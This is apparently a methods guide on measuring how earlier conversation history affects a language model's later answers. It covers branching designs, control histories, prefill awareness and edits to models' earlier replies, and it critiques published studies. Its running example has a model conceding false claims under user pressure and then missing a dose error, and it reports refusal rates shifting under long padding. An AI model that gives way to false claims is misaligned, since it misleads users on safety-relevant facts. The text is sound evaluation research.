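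*PersEvalBench* (2026) labels a response RIGHT if it uses the history properly, UNDER if it neglects information that applies and OVER if it uses information that doesn't. It specifies how the history should be used before the dialogue is generated. In its tests, language models acting as judges often mislabeled UNDER responses as OVER. An evaluator who asks a judge model to sort proper from improper influence after the fact could therefore mistake too little influence for too much.

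### The over-carry rate

Another approach is to ask the model which earlier turns it considers relevant. Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Continuity*, did this with ten models and defined the *over-carry rate*:

over-carry rate = (topic changes at which the model lists any earlier turn as relevant) ÷ (all topic changes)

If a conversation set contains 200 topic changes and the model lists at least one earlier turn at 30 of them, the rate is 15%, no matter how many turns it lists each time.

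The measure requires labels for where the topic changes and which earlier turns are relevant there. Sinha and colleagues got these labels by joining the opening turns of two unrelated conversations, so the correct list of relevant earlier turns is empty at the first user message from the second conversation. They had no equally simple way to measure the opposite error, leaving out turns that matter. A follow-up question rarely depends on everything said before it on the same topic, so someone would have to judge which turns it needs.

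The results varied greatly with the type of conversation. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, had an over-carry rate of 0.3% when the joined conversations were factual questions and answers, but 31% when they were personal chats. Adding a phrase such as "switching gears" at the join reduced the rate for personal chats to 18%. GPT-4o-mini scored best of the ten models at recognising unmarked topic changes in the personal chats, yet it listed earlier turns as relevant at every one of those changes. Some of these choices may be reasonable, since a remark about someone's family can be relevant to a later topic even when the two come from different conversations.

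The over-carry rate measures what a model lists, which can differ from what influences its answer. In the running example, the model might list no earlier turns and still correct the dose less often. Song and colleagues found a related mismatch in speech models. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations and examined cases where a model gave the answer belonging to the wrong recording. In 79% of these errors in one model and 94% in the other, the classifiers could still identify the relevant recording and match each recording to its answer. The models had the information needed to avoid the mistake but did not use it properly. The over-carry rate can therefore help show whether a model recognises a change of topic, but it can't replace comparing answers after different histories.

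### Branching

A branching design measures the content effect directly, without a crossover. The evaluator prepares the exposure and the control history, adds the same gap and probe to each, and sends them to the same version of the model in separate requests with the same settings. A third request contains only the probe. After many runs of each request, comparing the three average outcomes gives all three contrasts.

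The evaluator should run the branches in mixed order over the same period. If all the control runs came first and the provider updated the model halfway through, the update would look like an effect of the history.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* uses branching to investigate why models often do worse when a user reveals a task in pieces over several turns than when the user gives all the instructions at once. That comparison alone can't show whether the model's own earlier replies cause the drop, so the researchers replayed completed conversations with edited assistant replies and scored the final answers. They included a control matched for length, and in some replays they changed one assistant turn at a time to find out which turns affected the final answer.

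Asking the dose question before and after the false history in one conversation can give a different answer from asking it in separate conversations, though it may seem simpler. Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) show why in *Same Facts, Different Updates*. They asked four models how strongly they would prioritise each of two patients for treatment, then asked again with one added sentence about the patients' backgrounds, such as which was a primary caregiver. In one version, the second question came in the same conversation, so the model could see its first answer. In the other, the two questions were separate requests.

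Gibson and colleagues call the quantities from the two versions "related but non-identical estimands", where an estimand is the quantity a study sets out to estimate. The difference between the versions was statistically significant in 16 of 32 comparisons, which covered four models and eight kinds of background information. In 11 of the 16, the added sentence moved the model further towards the second patient when the model could see its earlier answer. In the other five, the move was larger when the model couldn't see that answer, and four of those five came from one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. Since the direction of the difference depends on the model, evaluators can't correct a before-and-after test by subtracting a standard amount.

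The researchers suggest that asking again with new information implies that the information should matter. Repeating the scenario word for word caused no significant shift, which fits this explanation. Separate branches also avoid this problem.

### When a sequence is still necessary

*Human participants* can't be copied. Suppose researchers want to know whether people who have spent ten turns with a flattering chatbot check the next chatbot's medical advice less carefully. They can randomly assign people to the flattering chatbot or a control, then give everyone the same advice to check. This estimates carryover but needs many people. If the researchers only want to know which of two chatbots helps people more, and expect little carryover, they can instead use a crossover, in which each person uses both chatbots in turn.

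The same choice arises in tests of live products, where the subjects are users. Guo and Deng (2015), in *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment*, describe crossover tests at Microsoft in which users switch versions after a week. Their extreme example of carryover is a bug so annoying that users who meet it in the first week don't return for the second. To measure carryover, they propose adding groups that stay on one version throughout, as in Balaam's design. They also advise dropping carryover from the model when it isn't statistically significant. This advice has the same weakness as Grizzle's two-stage procedure, although a test with millions of users is more likely to detect a real carryover effect.

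Sometimes a company can't test a change by giving it to only some users, because users affect one another. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) uses the example of a ride-hailing company testing a new pricing algorithm. If only some drivers get it, their behaviour changes conditions for the rest. The company can instead run a *switchback experiment*, which turns the change on and off for the whole city at random times. The same design could suit an AI office assistant that saves notes from its conversations in a store shared by all employees. If half the staff used a new version, its notes would reach the other half, so the company might switch the whole office between versions from day to day.

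The company then observes only one sequence of switches, though even four periods allow 16 possible on-off sequences. To compensate, researchers make assumptions about how long effects last. Bojinov and colleagues assume that effects vanish after a fixed number of periods, and cite evidence that the effect of surge pricing typically fades within an hour or two. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, allow effects that shrink exponentially but never quite vanish. The error of a standard switchback then falls no faster than T^(−1/3), where T is the number of periods, so halving the error takes at least eight times as many periods. They recommend a *burn-in*, discarding the observations just after each switch. With a burn-in, the error falls almost as fast as T^(−1/2), so halving it takes a little over four times as many periods.

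Neither assumption suits the office assistant. Its notes stay in the store until someone deletes them, so Monday's version can keep affecting answers for weeks, and a burn-in of a few hours won't help. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) lists significant carryover among the conditions that may make switchbacks unsuitable. Heavy traffic doesn't solve the problem either. If the assistant handles 10,000 conversations a day for two weeks and the company switches versions daily, the experiment has 140,000 conversations but only 14 random assignments. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) warns that the number of observations alone is a poor guide to a study's power.

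*Systems whose state can't be saved and restored* are the remaining case. Copying the visible conversation doesn't copy the emails an agent has sent, its changes to a database, or updates to a chat product's hidden memory. If the evaluator can open many separate test accounts, they can randomly assign each one to either the exposure or the control. If there is only one system, such as an agent that has managed a particular warehouse for months, the evaluator must run exposures and controls on it one after another in random order and rely on an assumption about how quickly their effects fade.

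### Choosing a design

| Situation | Design | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator controls everything in the model's context | Branching | The control history determines what the content effect means |
| An agent works in an environment that the evaluator can save and restore | Branching from a saved state | Restore files, databases and memory as well as the conversation |
| The evaluator can't restore the system but can start many separate copies | Random assignment of copies to exposure or control | Copies must not share memory or accounts |
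| People are the subjects, and the question is carryover | Random assignment to exposure or control, then the same task for everyone | Differences between people mean that the study needs a large sample |
| People are the subjects, and the question is which of two systems works better | Crossover, if little carryover is likely | Half the carryover gap remains in the pooled estimate |
| Users of a live product affect one another | Switchback with burn-in | It suits comparisons of versions whose effects fade quickly, and is a poor way to measure carryover |
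| Only one copy of the system exists, and the evaluator can't restore it | Exposures and controls in random order over time | The result depends on an assumption about how long effects last |

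## Building control histories

The 12-point content effect in the running example depends on the control as much as on the exposure. The exposure includes an argument that the model loses, but the control suggested earlier has no argument, so the effect could come from the false claims or from the argument.

To find out whether the false claims or the arguing caused the drop, the evaluator can write a control in which the user insists on true claims that sound wrong, such as that teaching at Oxford began before the Aztecs founded their capital. The prefilled replies object at first and concede by turn 10, as in the exposure. If the model still corrects the dose 90 times in 100 after this history, arguing and conceding didn't lower the correction rate, and the false claims account for the whole 12-point drop. If it corrects the dose only 84 times, half of the drop came from being argued into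 a concession.

### What to match

The table lists the features that a control history should share with the exposure, and what an evaluator could wrongly conclude if they differ.

| Feature | Example of a mismatch | What the evaluator might wrongly report |
|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | Ten exchanges in the exposure, two long ones in the control | An effect of the false claims, when the model has settled into a habit over many replies |
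| Tokens | 6,000 in the exposure, 2,000 in the control | Carryover, when the model simply does worse with longer inputs |
| Format | Chat in the exposure, numbered lists in the control | A missing correction, when the answer has only changed its layout |
| Task type | Judging claims in the exposure, writing poems in the control | An effect of false claims, when judging anything would have done the same |
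| Tone | An irritated user in the exposure, a polite one in the control | An effect of false claims, when the model is reacting to hostility |
| Length of the model's replies | One line each in the exposure, a paragraph each in the control | A failure to notice the error, when the model has only become brief |

Evaluators can easily overlook the last row because they tend to think of the history as something the user did. But Huang and colleagues found that models carry over both errors and quirks of style from their own earlier replies. A model whose last ten replies were one line each may answer the dose question in one line, giving only a schedule for the tablets.

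Evaluators should count tokens with the tested model's own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Two histories with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens, especially if one contains code, figures or another language. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* matched the lengths of its edited replies by counting the stretches of text between spaces, which is convenient when comparing many models but only approximates the token count.

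Neither history should contain anything that competes with the answer to the probe. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text and asked for the code. In one small model, with about 2,000 tokens of text, a single sentence giving the river a different code typically cut the probability of the right answer to about a quarter. Sentences about the codes of other things made very little difference. The task was artificial and the models had at most 3 billion parameters, but the precaution is easy to take. If the probe asks about a painkiller dose, for example, a control history can include the date of Waterloo but shouldn't mention that a Victorian chemist took 8 grams of the drug every day.

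### What length does on its own

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, researchers inserted irrelevant essays between the facts of a problem and the question about them. In a separate request, they checked whether the model could still copy out the problem word for word. With the input extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B copied 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, but its accuracy on those problems fell by 24.2%. Across the tasks, much of the loss appeared by 7,000 tokens. A length difference of a few thousand tokens may therefore matter more between two short histories than between two long ones.

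Evaluators usually put the whole probe at the end of the conversation. The most similar condition in that experiment placed 30,000 tokens of blank space before the complete problem. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% in Llama and 17% in Mistral, another small open model.

With larger commercial models, the direction of the effect varied. On school mathematics problems with 30,000 tokens of blank space in the middle, GPT-4o scored 7 points lower than without padding, while Gemini 2.0 scored 6 points higher. Both models are now old, but these results still make it unsafe to run an unmatched comparison and then subtract a standard allowance for length.

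*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* disputes the explanation. Visible neutral text did no harm in its retrieval task, so it attributes much of the damage in earlier work to odd padding, such as hidden text that leaves long gaps in the model's position numbering. It recommends that claims about length be tested against a control with visible, neutral text in the same positions. But the essays in the earlier experiment were also visible, and they did harm. The two papers used different tasks, and *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* allows that length may still hurt reasoning. It tested visible filler on MMLU only up to about 4,000 tokens, so it remains uncertain how much a long stretch of ordinary conversation harms performance on a later reasoning question. An evaluator can avoid this dispute by using ordinary prose of the same length in both histories.

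Length can also change how often a model refuses harmful requests. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents harmful tasks together with up to 200,000 random tokens. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%, to about 10% according to the abstract and to about half its starting level according to the results section. An exposure much longer than its control might therefore seem to make one model more cautious and the other less cautious because of its length.

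Neither change is much evidence of how willing the models are to do harm. With 200,000 tokens of padding, Grok 4 Fast scored zero even on harmless tasks, and GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals.

GPT-4.1-nano scored highest when the padding was unrelated fiction and lowest when it described other tasks. Padding lowered scores less when it came before the task, where a conversation history would go, than when it came after. Most of the results come from padding placed after the task, so they probably overstate the effect of a long history.

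The language of the filler can affect performance. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) padded spelling questions with Korean prose, English translations, symbols or numbered lists. Two models' performance varied strongly with the type of filler and was particularly poor when English text surrounded questions with 100 options.

### When harmless turns do harm

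*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a well-chosen control. In all three versions of its test, a user reveals a task over several messages, and the right answer is the same. The plain version has no interruption. In the exposure version, the user proposes changing one requirement and then withdraws the proposal. For example, a customer who is buying four bags suggests two and then goes back to four. In the control version, the user instead asks two clarifying questions about the same requirement, so the control matches the exposure in topic and number of turns.

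Across 414 tasks and eight models, average accuracy was 55.4% in the plain version, 51.0% after the clarifying questions and 47.4% after the withdrawn proposal. Without the clarifying-question control, the researchers would have attributed the full 8.1-point drop to the withdrawn proposal. The two harmless questions alone lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, so the proposal accounts for only 3.6.

On coding tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 88% in the plain version, 58% after the clarifying questions and 81% after the withdrawn proposal. These particular clarifying questions, used as the control, probably had a strong effect of their own. The alternative is that withdrawing a proposal improved the model's code by 23 points, the difference between the last two scores. A neutral-looking history can still affect the model, and an evaluator with a single control can't tell whether it has. A second control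 with different wording gives some protection, because very different scores from the two controls would show that the measured content effect depends on which one the evaluator uses.

### A case study: earlier verdicts

*AMEL* (Sid-Ali, 2026) tests whether a run of negative judgments makes a model's next judgment more negative. Sid-Ali made 84,088 calls to 12 models, asking them to judge, yes or no, whether a piece of code was ready for use, a comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. Each of 63 test items appeared in a fresh context and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier judgments. The earlier answers were 90% "no" in some histories, 90% "yes" in others and evenly split in the rest. The model answered each item ten times in each condition.

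Sid-Ali concluded that models drift towards the verdict that dominates the history, and that negative histories have a stronger effect than positive ones. Sid-Ali treats a negative score as a move towards "no", and reported average scores of −0.113 after mostly-no histories, +0.053 after mostly-yes histories and −0.101 after balanced ones.

The paper's own equation gives the opposite reading. It defines the score as

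score = P(target answer after the history) − P(target answer in a fresh context)

The target answer is "no" for the mostly-no and balanced histories, and "yes" for the mostly-yes histories. A score of −0.113 after a mostly-no history therefore means that the model answered "no" *less* often than in a fresh context. Sid-Ali leaves out answers that are neither a clear yes nor a clear no, so a fall in "no" is an equal rise in "yes". This puts all three results on one scale:

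| History | Target answer | Reported score | Change in P(yes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly no | no | −0.113 | +0.113 |
| Balanced | no | −0.101 | +0.101 |
| Mostly yes | yes | +0.053 | +0.053 |

All three kinds of history made the models more likely to say "yes".

Other results in the paper support this reading. In a follow-up on the code questions, Sid-Ali recorded the probability that GPT-4.1 Nano would begin its answer with "yes". It averaged 0.13 in a fresh context and rose after both mostly-no and mostly-yes histories. The paper also lists five comments that the same model called inappropriate in all ten fresh-context runs and appropriate in all ten runs after a mostly-no history. Each has a score of −1.00, which Sid-Ali explains as the model moving away from the history's verdict.

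Simple arithmetic also provides a check on the balanced histories. On the code questions, they changed the scores of GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B, one by −0.30 and the other by −0.45. GPT-4.1 Nano's probability of "yes" started at about 0.13, so it could have risen by either amount but could not have fallen by that much.

On the published evidence, the equation is much more likely to be right than the text, but some doubt remains. According to the summary in the study's code repository, chutapp's *AMEL*, models shift towards the history's prevailing verdict. The analysis code might also differ from the published equation in one of the arms. The repository's main data file records the type of history and the model's answer for each response, so counting the "yes" answers in each arm would show which is right.

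### What is left of the polarity effect

If the equation is right, most of the shift is a presence effect, since a balanced history favours neither verdict yet raised P(yes) by 10 points. P(yes) was 6 points higher after a run of "no" than after a run of "yes", which is the opposite direction from the paper's conclusion.

The claim that negative histories have more influence also depends on the baseline. Mostly-no histories shifted the models more than mostly-yes histories did when both were compared with a fresh context. But the balanced history is the better control for this question, and compared with it, mostly-no histories raised P(yes) by about 1 point, while mostly-yes histories lowered it by about 5. The paper's main effect, a standardised −0.17, has no clear meaning because it averages scores based on "no" with scores based on "yes".

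The reversal is clearer on borderline items. Sid-Ali fitted a statistical model that estimates these separately, giving +0.21 on the common scale after mostly-no histories, +0.16 after balanced ones and +0.04 after mostly-yes ones, a difference of 17 points between the two skewed histories. A contrast effect could explain this, since a mediocre piece of code may look better after a series of terrible ones. The mostly-no histories consist largely of bad items that deserved their rejections, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the earlier items' quality from that of the model's earlier verdicts. The estimates are also less precise than the number of calls suggests, because all the calls reuse the same 63 items.

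The scoring program couldn't classify some answers, which is another reason to prefer a control history to a fresh context. These made up 9.7% of answers in fresh contexts and between 6.3% and 7.4% after the three kinds of history. A model that has seen a series of clear verdicts may be more likely to give another, whereas in a fresh context it more often hedges. When Sid-Ali filled in the missing answers in the two most extreme ways, the headline effect ranged from −0.025 to −0.32. The three history arms have similar shares of unclassified answers, so comparisons between them are less affected by this problem.

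### Any conversation, or the same kind of task?

The balanced histories might have raised P(yes) because any conversation does so, or because these conversations consisted of judgments. Sid-Ali tested this with histories of factual exchanges in which the model made no judgments. For one model, the score was −0.05 after factual exchanges and −0.30 after balanced judgments. For the other, the scores were −0.18 and −0.45.

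On the P(yes) scale, having any earlier conversation accounts for 5 of the 30 points in one model and 18 of the 45 in the other. The remaining 25 and 27 points depend on the earlier conversation including judgments. Earlier verdicts may show the model how strict to be. GPT-4.1 Nano rated nearly all the code as not ready in a fresh context, and earlier examples of code passing may have made it less strict.

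This is the best available evidence for matching the type of task in a control history. If an evaluator found a 25-point difference in results between a history of rejections and one of factual chat, that would not show that the rejections caused it, because an even mix of approvals and rejections could have produced just as large a change. In the running example, a user who challenges historical claims makes the model assess whether statements are true, but a control about holiday plans would not, so an evaluator could wrongly attribute a difference to the challenges.

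### Why the position test can't show persistence

Sid-Ali also built 50-turn histories from five skewed turns and 45 balanced ones, with the skewed turns at the start, at the end, or spread throughout. GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B then averaged −0.36 on the code questions when the skewed turns came first, −0.39 when they came last and −0.38 when they were spread out. Sid-Ali concluded that position doesn't matter and that five skewed turns anywhere are enough to produce the full effect.

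The balanced history alone, however, gave these two models scores of −0.30 and −0.45 on the same questions, an average of about −0.375. The balanced turns therefore account for the whole shift, and the five skewed turns added no visible effect at any position. Without this control, the scores could be mistaken for strong evidence that five skewed turns at the start kept all their influence through 45 later ones. In fact, the scores would look the same whether that influence lasted for all 45 turns or vanished after one.

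The experiment needed another arm, with 50 balanced turns and no skewed ones. Any persistent effect of the five early turns would have appeared as a difference from that arm. The existing balanced scores come from a separate part of the study, so comparing against them is approximate and could miss a small effect.

The finding that 5 earlier turns affect the score as much as 50 has a similar limitation. Sid-Ali found almost no relationship between history length and the score, but the presence effect makes up most of that score. The result suggests that the presence effect appears early and then levels off. To learn whether the polarity effect grows with more turns, a researcher would have to compare the skewed and balanced histories at each length.

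### A recipe for three arms

The evaluator can build the fresh, control and exposure arms as follows.

1. Write the exposure first, and state in one sentence what it contains that the control will lack. In the running example, that could be "the claims the model accepts are false".

2. Make the control by editing the exposure. Replace each false claim with a true one of similar length and obscurity, and keep the objections, the user's insistence and the concessions. Where the replacement is shorter, add an ordinary sentence on the same subject. Don't fill the space with blanks or random characters.

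3. Compare the two histories turn by turn. The user messages should have about the same number of tokens in both, and so should the model's replies, since equal totals can hide a talkative user in one history and a talkative model in the other. Set the tolerance before running anything, for example 5% per turn.

4. Remove anything related to the probe from both histories. Here that means medicines, doses, tablets and arguments about safety.

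5. Write several pairs of histories, each with different historical claims. With only one pair, a peculiarity of a single sentence could produce the whole difference.

6. Write a second control for some of the pairs. It could use true claims about geography, with the same pattern of objection and concession. If the model corrects the dose 90 times in 100 after one control and 80 times after the other, a 12-point content effect isn't secure, and the evaluator needs to find out what differs between the controls before testing more exposures.

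7. Add the same spreadsheet turns and the same dose question to every history, and send the dose question alone as the fresh arm.

8. Score every arm on the same outcome, such as whether the reply corrects the dose. Don't change the target answer from one arm to another. Publish the raw counts for each arm, including replies that the grader couldn't classify.

The last step takes very little work, and it would have exposed the problem in *AMEL*. A side-by-side comparison of the four conditions would have shown that all three histories raised the percentage of "yes" answers.

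## Separating the user's messages from the model's own replies

In the running example, the user wrote the false claims and the model wrote the objections and concessions, so either the user's messages or the model's replies could have caused the 12-point drop in dose corrections. The model may be responding to a user who gets facts wrong, or it may be continuing a pattern of agreement from its own earlier replies. With a live or simulated user, the model's concessions can also have an indirect effect by changing what the user writes next.

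Whether a lingering effect comes from the user's messages or the model's own replies affects what a developer can do about it. Software can drop or shorten the model's old replies fairly easily, but dropping the user's messages loses what the user asked for.

### Three ways to supply the history

An evaluator can script only the user's messages and let the tested model answer each one, script both sides of the conversation, or have a second language model play the user.

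| Method | What it holds fixed | What is unrealistic | Effect it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted user messages | The user's side | The user never reacts to the replies | The effect of these messages, including any that works through the model's own replies |
| Prefilled history | Both sides | The model may never have written such replies | The effect of this particular text |
| Live simulation | Only the simulator's instructions | The simulator may not behave like a real user | The effect of meeting this kind of user, including the user's reactions |

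Scripted messages can stop making sense when the model departs from the script. If the sixth message begins "Now that you've accepted Waterloo" and the model hasn't, the model has to deal with a confused user as well as a false claim. *SimulatorArena* (2025) criticises benchmarks with pre-written user messages for producing unnatural, shallow conversations.

A simulated user can respond sensibly, but the result then depends on the simulator. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) ran the same tasks with two simulated users, GPT-4o and a model trained to write as users do. The second produced more varied conversations, and the assistant scored lower with it. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated conversations with about 1,000 real ones and found that the quality of the simulation varied between subject areas. A simulator validated on coding questions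 therefore may not behave realistically when asking about medicines.

An evaluator can estimate how much the user's reactions contribute by running the test with a simulated user writing turns 11 to 39, and again with those messages fixed. If the false history lowers the correction rate by 15 points with the simulated user and by 12 with fixed messages, roughly 3 points would come from changes in the user's later messages.

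### Replies the model did not write

Prefilling gives the most control, and Anthropic prefills real conversations in some safety tests, but a model may not accept the inserted replies as its own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2026) collected low-stakes questions on which a model always gave the same preference, such as whether it prefers independent or blockbuster games. They then inserted an earlier reply that chose the other option and asked for a final answer. In 28% of these trials, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference but, when asked, still said that it had written the inserted reply. A transcript can therefore look normal even when the prefill has not worked as intended.

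Across three ways of inserting text, the same model identified between 9% and 35% of the replies that went against its preferences, with no false alarms. An unfamiliar writing style mainly made models more likely to recognize that a reply wasn't theirs, while a conflict with their preferences mainly made them more likely to abandon it.

This is a problem for the running example because a prefilled reply conceding that Napoleon won at Waterloo is out of character for most models, while one agreeing to a true claim is not. If the model detects that the false concession is out of character, it may answer more carefully afterward, which would hide some of the carryover. Using concessions that the tested model wrote itself under pressure should help. The evaluator can also ask the model in a separate branch whether it wrote the earlier replies, and compare its answers after the two histories.

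The evaluator should also inspect the raw request. In one test by Wang and colleagues, the evaluation software had inserted hidden formatting tags into GPT-5.2's replies, and Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a clue to who had written the replies.

### Revealing a task in pieces

Much of the evidence on models' own replies comes from tasks designed by Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split ordinary test questions into *shards*, each containing one piece of information. For example, a user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The user adds in later messages that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses two to melting every 15 minutes. GPT-4o-mini plays the user and picks the next shard to suit the model's last reply.

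"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" reports on more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task. Scores averaged 39% lower when the question was reworded as a set of shorter pieces and sent over several turns than when the original came in one message. Listing all the pieces in one message preserved 95% of the original performance, so the rewording explains little of the drop.

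Laban and colleagues suspected that models answer too early and then rely on those answers. On coding and mathematics tasks, scores averaged 30.9 out of 100 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth. However, the questions that models answer early may also be harder. In another test, a final message told the model that its earlier solutions were wrong and repeated all the information. GPT-4o's score rose from 59 to 77, still well below the 93 it achieved when given the full question at the start. The earlier replies could explain the remaining gap, but so could anything else in the longer conversation.

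### Replacing the replies

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* tests the suspicion by changing the model's earlier replies. The researchers ran the sharded tasks on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They then replaced every reply except the last in each conversation with "Acknowledged" and had the same model write a new final reply.

Removing the models' replies raised the average score across 2,973 conversations from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1, a gain of 0.027 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.041). Splitting the tasks had lowered these models' scores by 0.14 to 0.22, so the gain recovered only a small part of the loss on average.

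Because the replacement also shortened the history, the researchers ran a length-matched version, repeating "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. In 264 conversations, the gain was 0.069 with the short replacements and 0.068 with the length-matched ones. Shortening the replies therefore explains little of the gain, though the interval for the difference includes effects of nearly 0.04 in either direction.

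The overall average effect is small because large effects in opposite directions partly cancel. Removing the model's earlier replies raised scores by 0.223 on tasks that required calls to other software, but lowered them by 0.133 on coding tasks. It raised the average scores of four models and lowered DeepSeek V3.2's by 0.149. The drop on coding tasks is a reason for caution about the earlier correlation between early answers and low coding scores. Models may write worse code without their earlier replies because even a flawed draft is a useful starting point.

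The researchers call their one-turn edits Turn Surgery. They replaced a single model reply with "Acknowledged", left everything before it unchanged, resent the later user messages, and had the model rewrite all the later replies. They applied this to 237 conversations in which the model had done much worse than when it got the full question in one message. Averaged over the recorded outcomes, scores rose by 0.148. Weighting each conversation equally, 31.5% of the edits helped, 10.8% hurt and 57.6% changed nothing. At least one edit helped in 63.7% of the conversations.

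### Rerunning failures without an edit

The 0.148 gain is hard to interpret because the researchers chose conversations that had gone badly. Some of those failures were bad luck, so a second attempt would probably go better even without any edit (*regression to the mean*).

In the running example, the model misses the dose error in 22 of 100 runs after the false history. If every run has the same 78% chance of a correction, rerunning those 22 conversations unchanged will produce a correction in about 17 of them. An evaluator who deleted the model's concessions before the rerun could easily credit the deletion with those 17 corrections. In practice, some scenarios are harder than others, so fewer of the failures would recover, but some usually would. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), a model retried questions it had answered wrongly, without any advice and without seeing its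 first answer, and got 21.4% of them right.

For four of the six tasks in Turn Surgery, every chosen conversation had scored 0, so a new run could only match or improve on that score. Turn Surgery also tried about six edits per conversation, which gave each conversation more chances to succeed by luck. In 48.4% of the conversations on these four tasks, at least one edit turned failure into success. But if an unedited rerun succeeded 10% of the time, six independent reruns would produce at least one success in 47% of conversations. The 48.4% is therefore poor evidence that the edits worked, though this calculation doesn't rule out that they had an effect.

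The solution is an *unedited-replay control*. The evaluator starts two new runs from the same point, one with the edited reply and one with the original, and has the model regenerate its replies at the same later turns in both. An unlucky result in the recorded run then doesn't affect the comparison.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* includes this control for 40 conversations with one model, Qwen3-14B. Over 219 edits, the edited runs scored 0.0847 higher than the unedited ones, with an interval from 0.027 to 0.154. The edit improved the result in 57 cases, worsened it in 35 and made no difference in 127. Changing a single earlier reply therefore affects later answers. But the 0.148 gain comes from 237 conversations with five models, so subtracting 0.0847 from it would not show how much of that gain was regression to the mean.

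Comparing against an unedited rerun controls for luck in the recorded run, but the 40 conversations are still not typical, because they were failures. Replacing all the earlier replies in these conversations raised scores by 0.358 over an unedited rerun, compared with an average gain of 0.027 in the large sample. Failed conversations are more likely to contain misleading replies, so replacing the replies is more likely to help and less likely to hurt. The 0.358 gain applies only to similar failures.

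The 0.027 estimate is safer because the researchers didn't select those conversations for having failed. However, selection can also happen during a conversation. Laban and colleagues' simulator stops as soon as the model gives a correct answer. If the recorded conversations followed that rule, they include some lucky successes that a new run would not repeat, and 0.027 is an underestimate.

Evaluators still need a control when they set the temperature to 0, which makes the model choose the most probable next token each time. The researchers used this setting throughout and reran the most influential edit from each of 60 conversations twice. The edit's effect (helped, harmed or changed nothing) was the same in all three runs for only 43 of the 60. Laban and colleagues also found that good and bad runs of the same sharded task still differed by about 30 points at temperature 0. An evaluator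 therefore needs several edited and several unedited runs of each conversation.

### A placeholder is also a reply

Replacing a reply with "Acknowledged" removes the original content but also shows the model a new pattern to follow. *The Cost of Conversation* (Suresh, Sonale and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this danger with questions about videos. A scripted user gives one clue per turn about, for example, which object they mean, and the clues stay the same whatever the model replies.

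Deleting the model's earlier replies raised accuracy in all six models tested, by 2.4 to 12.1 percentage points. Replacing them with "Noted." raised accuracy in four of the six. But Kimi-VL-A3B's accuracy fell from 20.8% to 7.9%, because it copied "Noted." as its final answer to 2,126 of the 3,218 questions. Deleting the replies instead raised its accuracy to 27.1%. An evaluator who had tried only the placeholder would have concluded that this model's earlier replies helped it. Similar copying might explain some of DeepSeek's drop in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*.

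The deletion results also show how much of the loss came from the user's messages. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 44.6% with its replies in the context, 50.8% without them, and 52.1% when all the clues came in one message, so deleting the replies recovered most of its loss. LLaVA-Video-7B scored 22.4%, 24.8% and 31.3% in the same three conditions, so most of its loss remained without its replies.

In a separate test, Suresh and colleagues replaced the model's replies with a consistent wrong answer. Qwen3-VL-8B's score fell by 28.9 points, but GPT-4.1's fell by only 2.2. Testing only one model would not have shown this difference.

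For the running example, the evaluator can reduce the placeholder problem by using the same placeholder after both the false and the true claims:

| Model's earlier replies | Corrections after false claims | Corrections after true claims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 78 in 100 | 90 in 100 | −12 points |
| All "Noted." | 87 in 100 | 91 in 100 | −4 points |

With these invented results, the user's false claims lower the correction rate by 4 points when the model's replies are the same in both histories. The other 8 points depend on what the model wrote. Any general effect of "Noted." cancels out if it is the same in both columns. If the model starts answering the dose question with "Noted.", both rates drop sharply and the comparison is useless, so the evaluator should read some of the answers before trusting the table.

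### Removing replies from real conversations

Sharded tasks are unusual because every message adds to one question. Huang and colleagues used 350 real conversations on a variety of subjects. They kept the user's messages, replaced the assistant's replies with "[Response provided]", and told the model what this placeholder meant. GPT-5 then judged which answer was better, the one written with the full history or the one written without the earlier replies.

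Removing the model's earlier replies modestly reduced quality overall, but the effect depended on the type of question. For both Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2, self-contained requests fared about equally well either way, while follow-up questions benefited from the earlier replies. Even among follow-ups, the answer written without those replies won about 40% of comparisons for Qwen3-4B and 30% for GPT-5.2, often because the user's messages contained enough information to write a new answer. The paracetamol question is self-contained, so the model shouldn't need its earlier replies to answer it.

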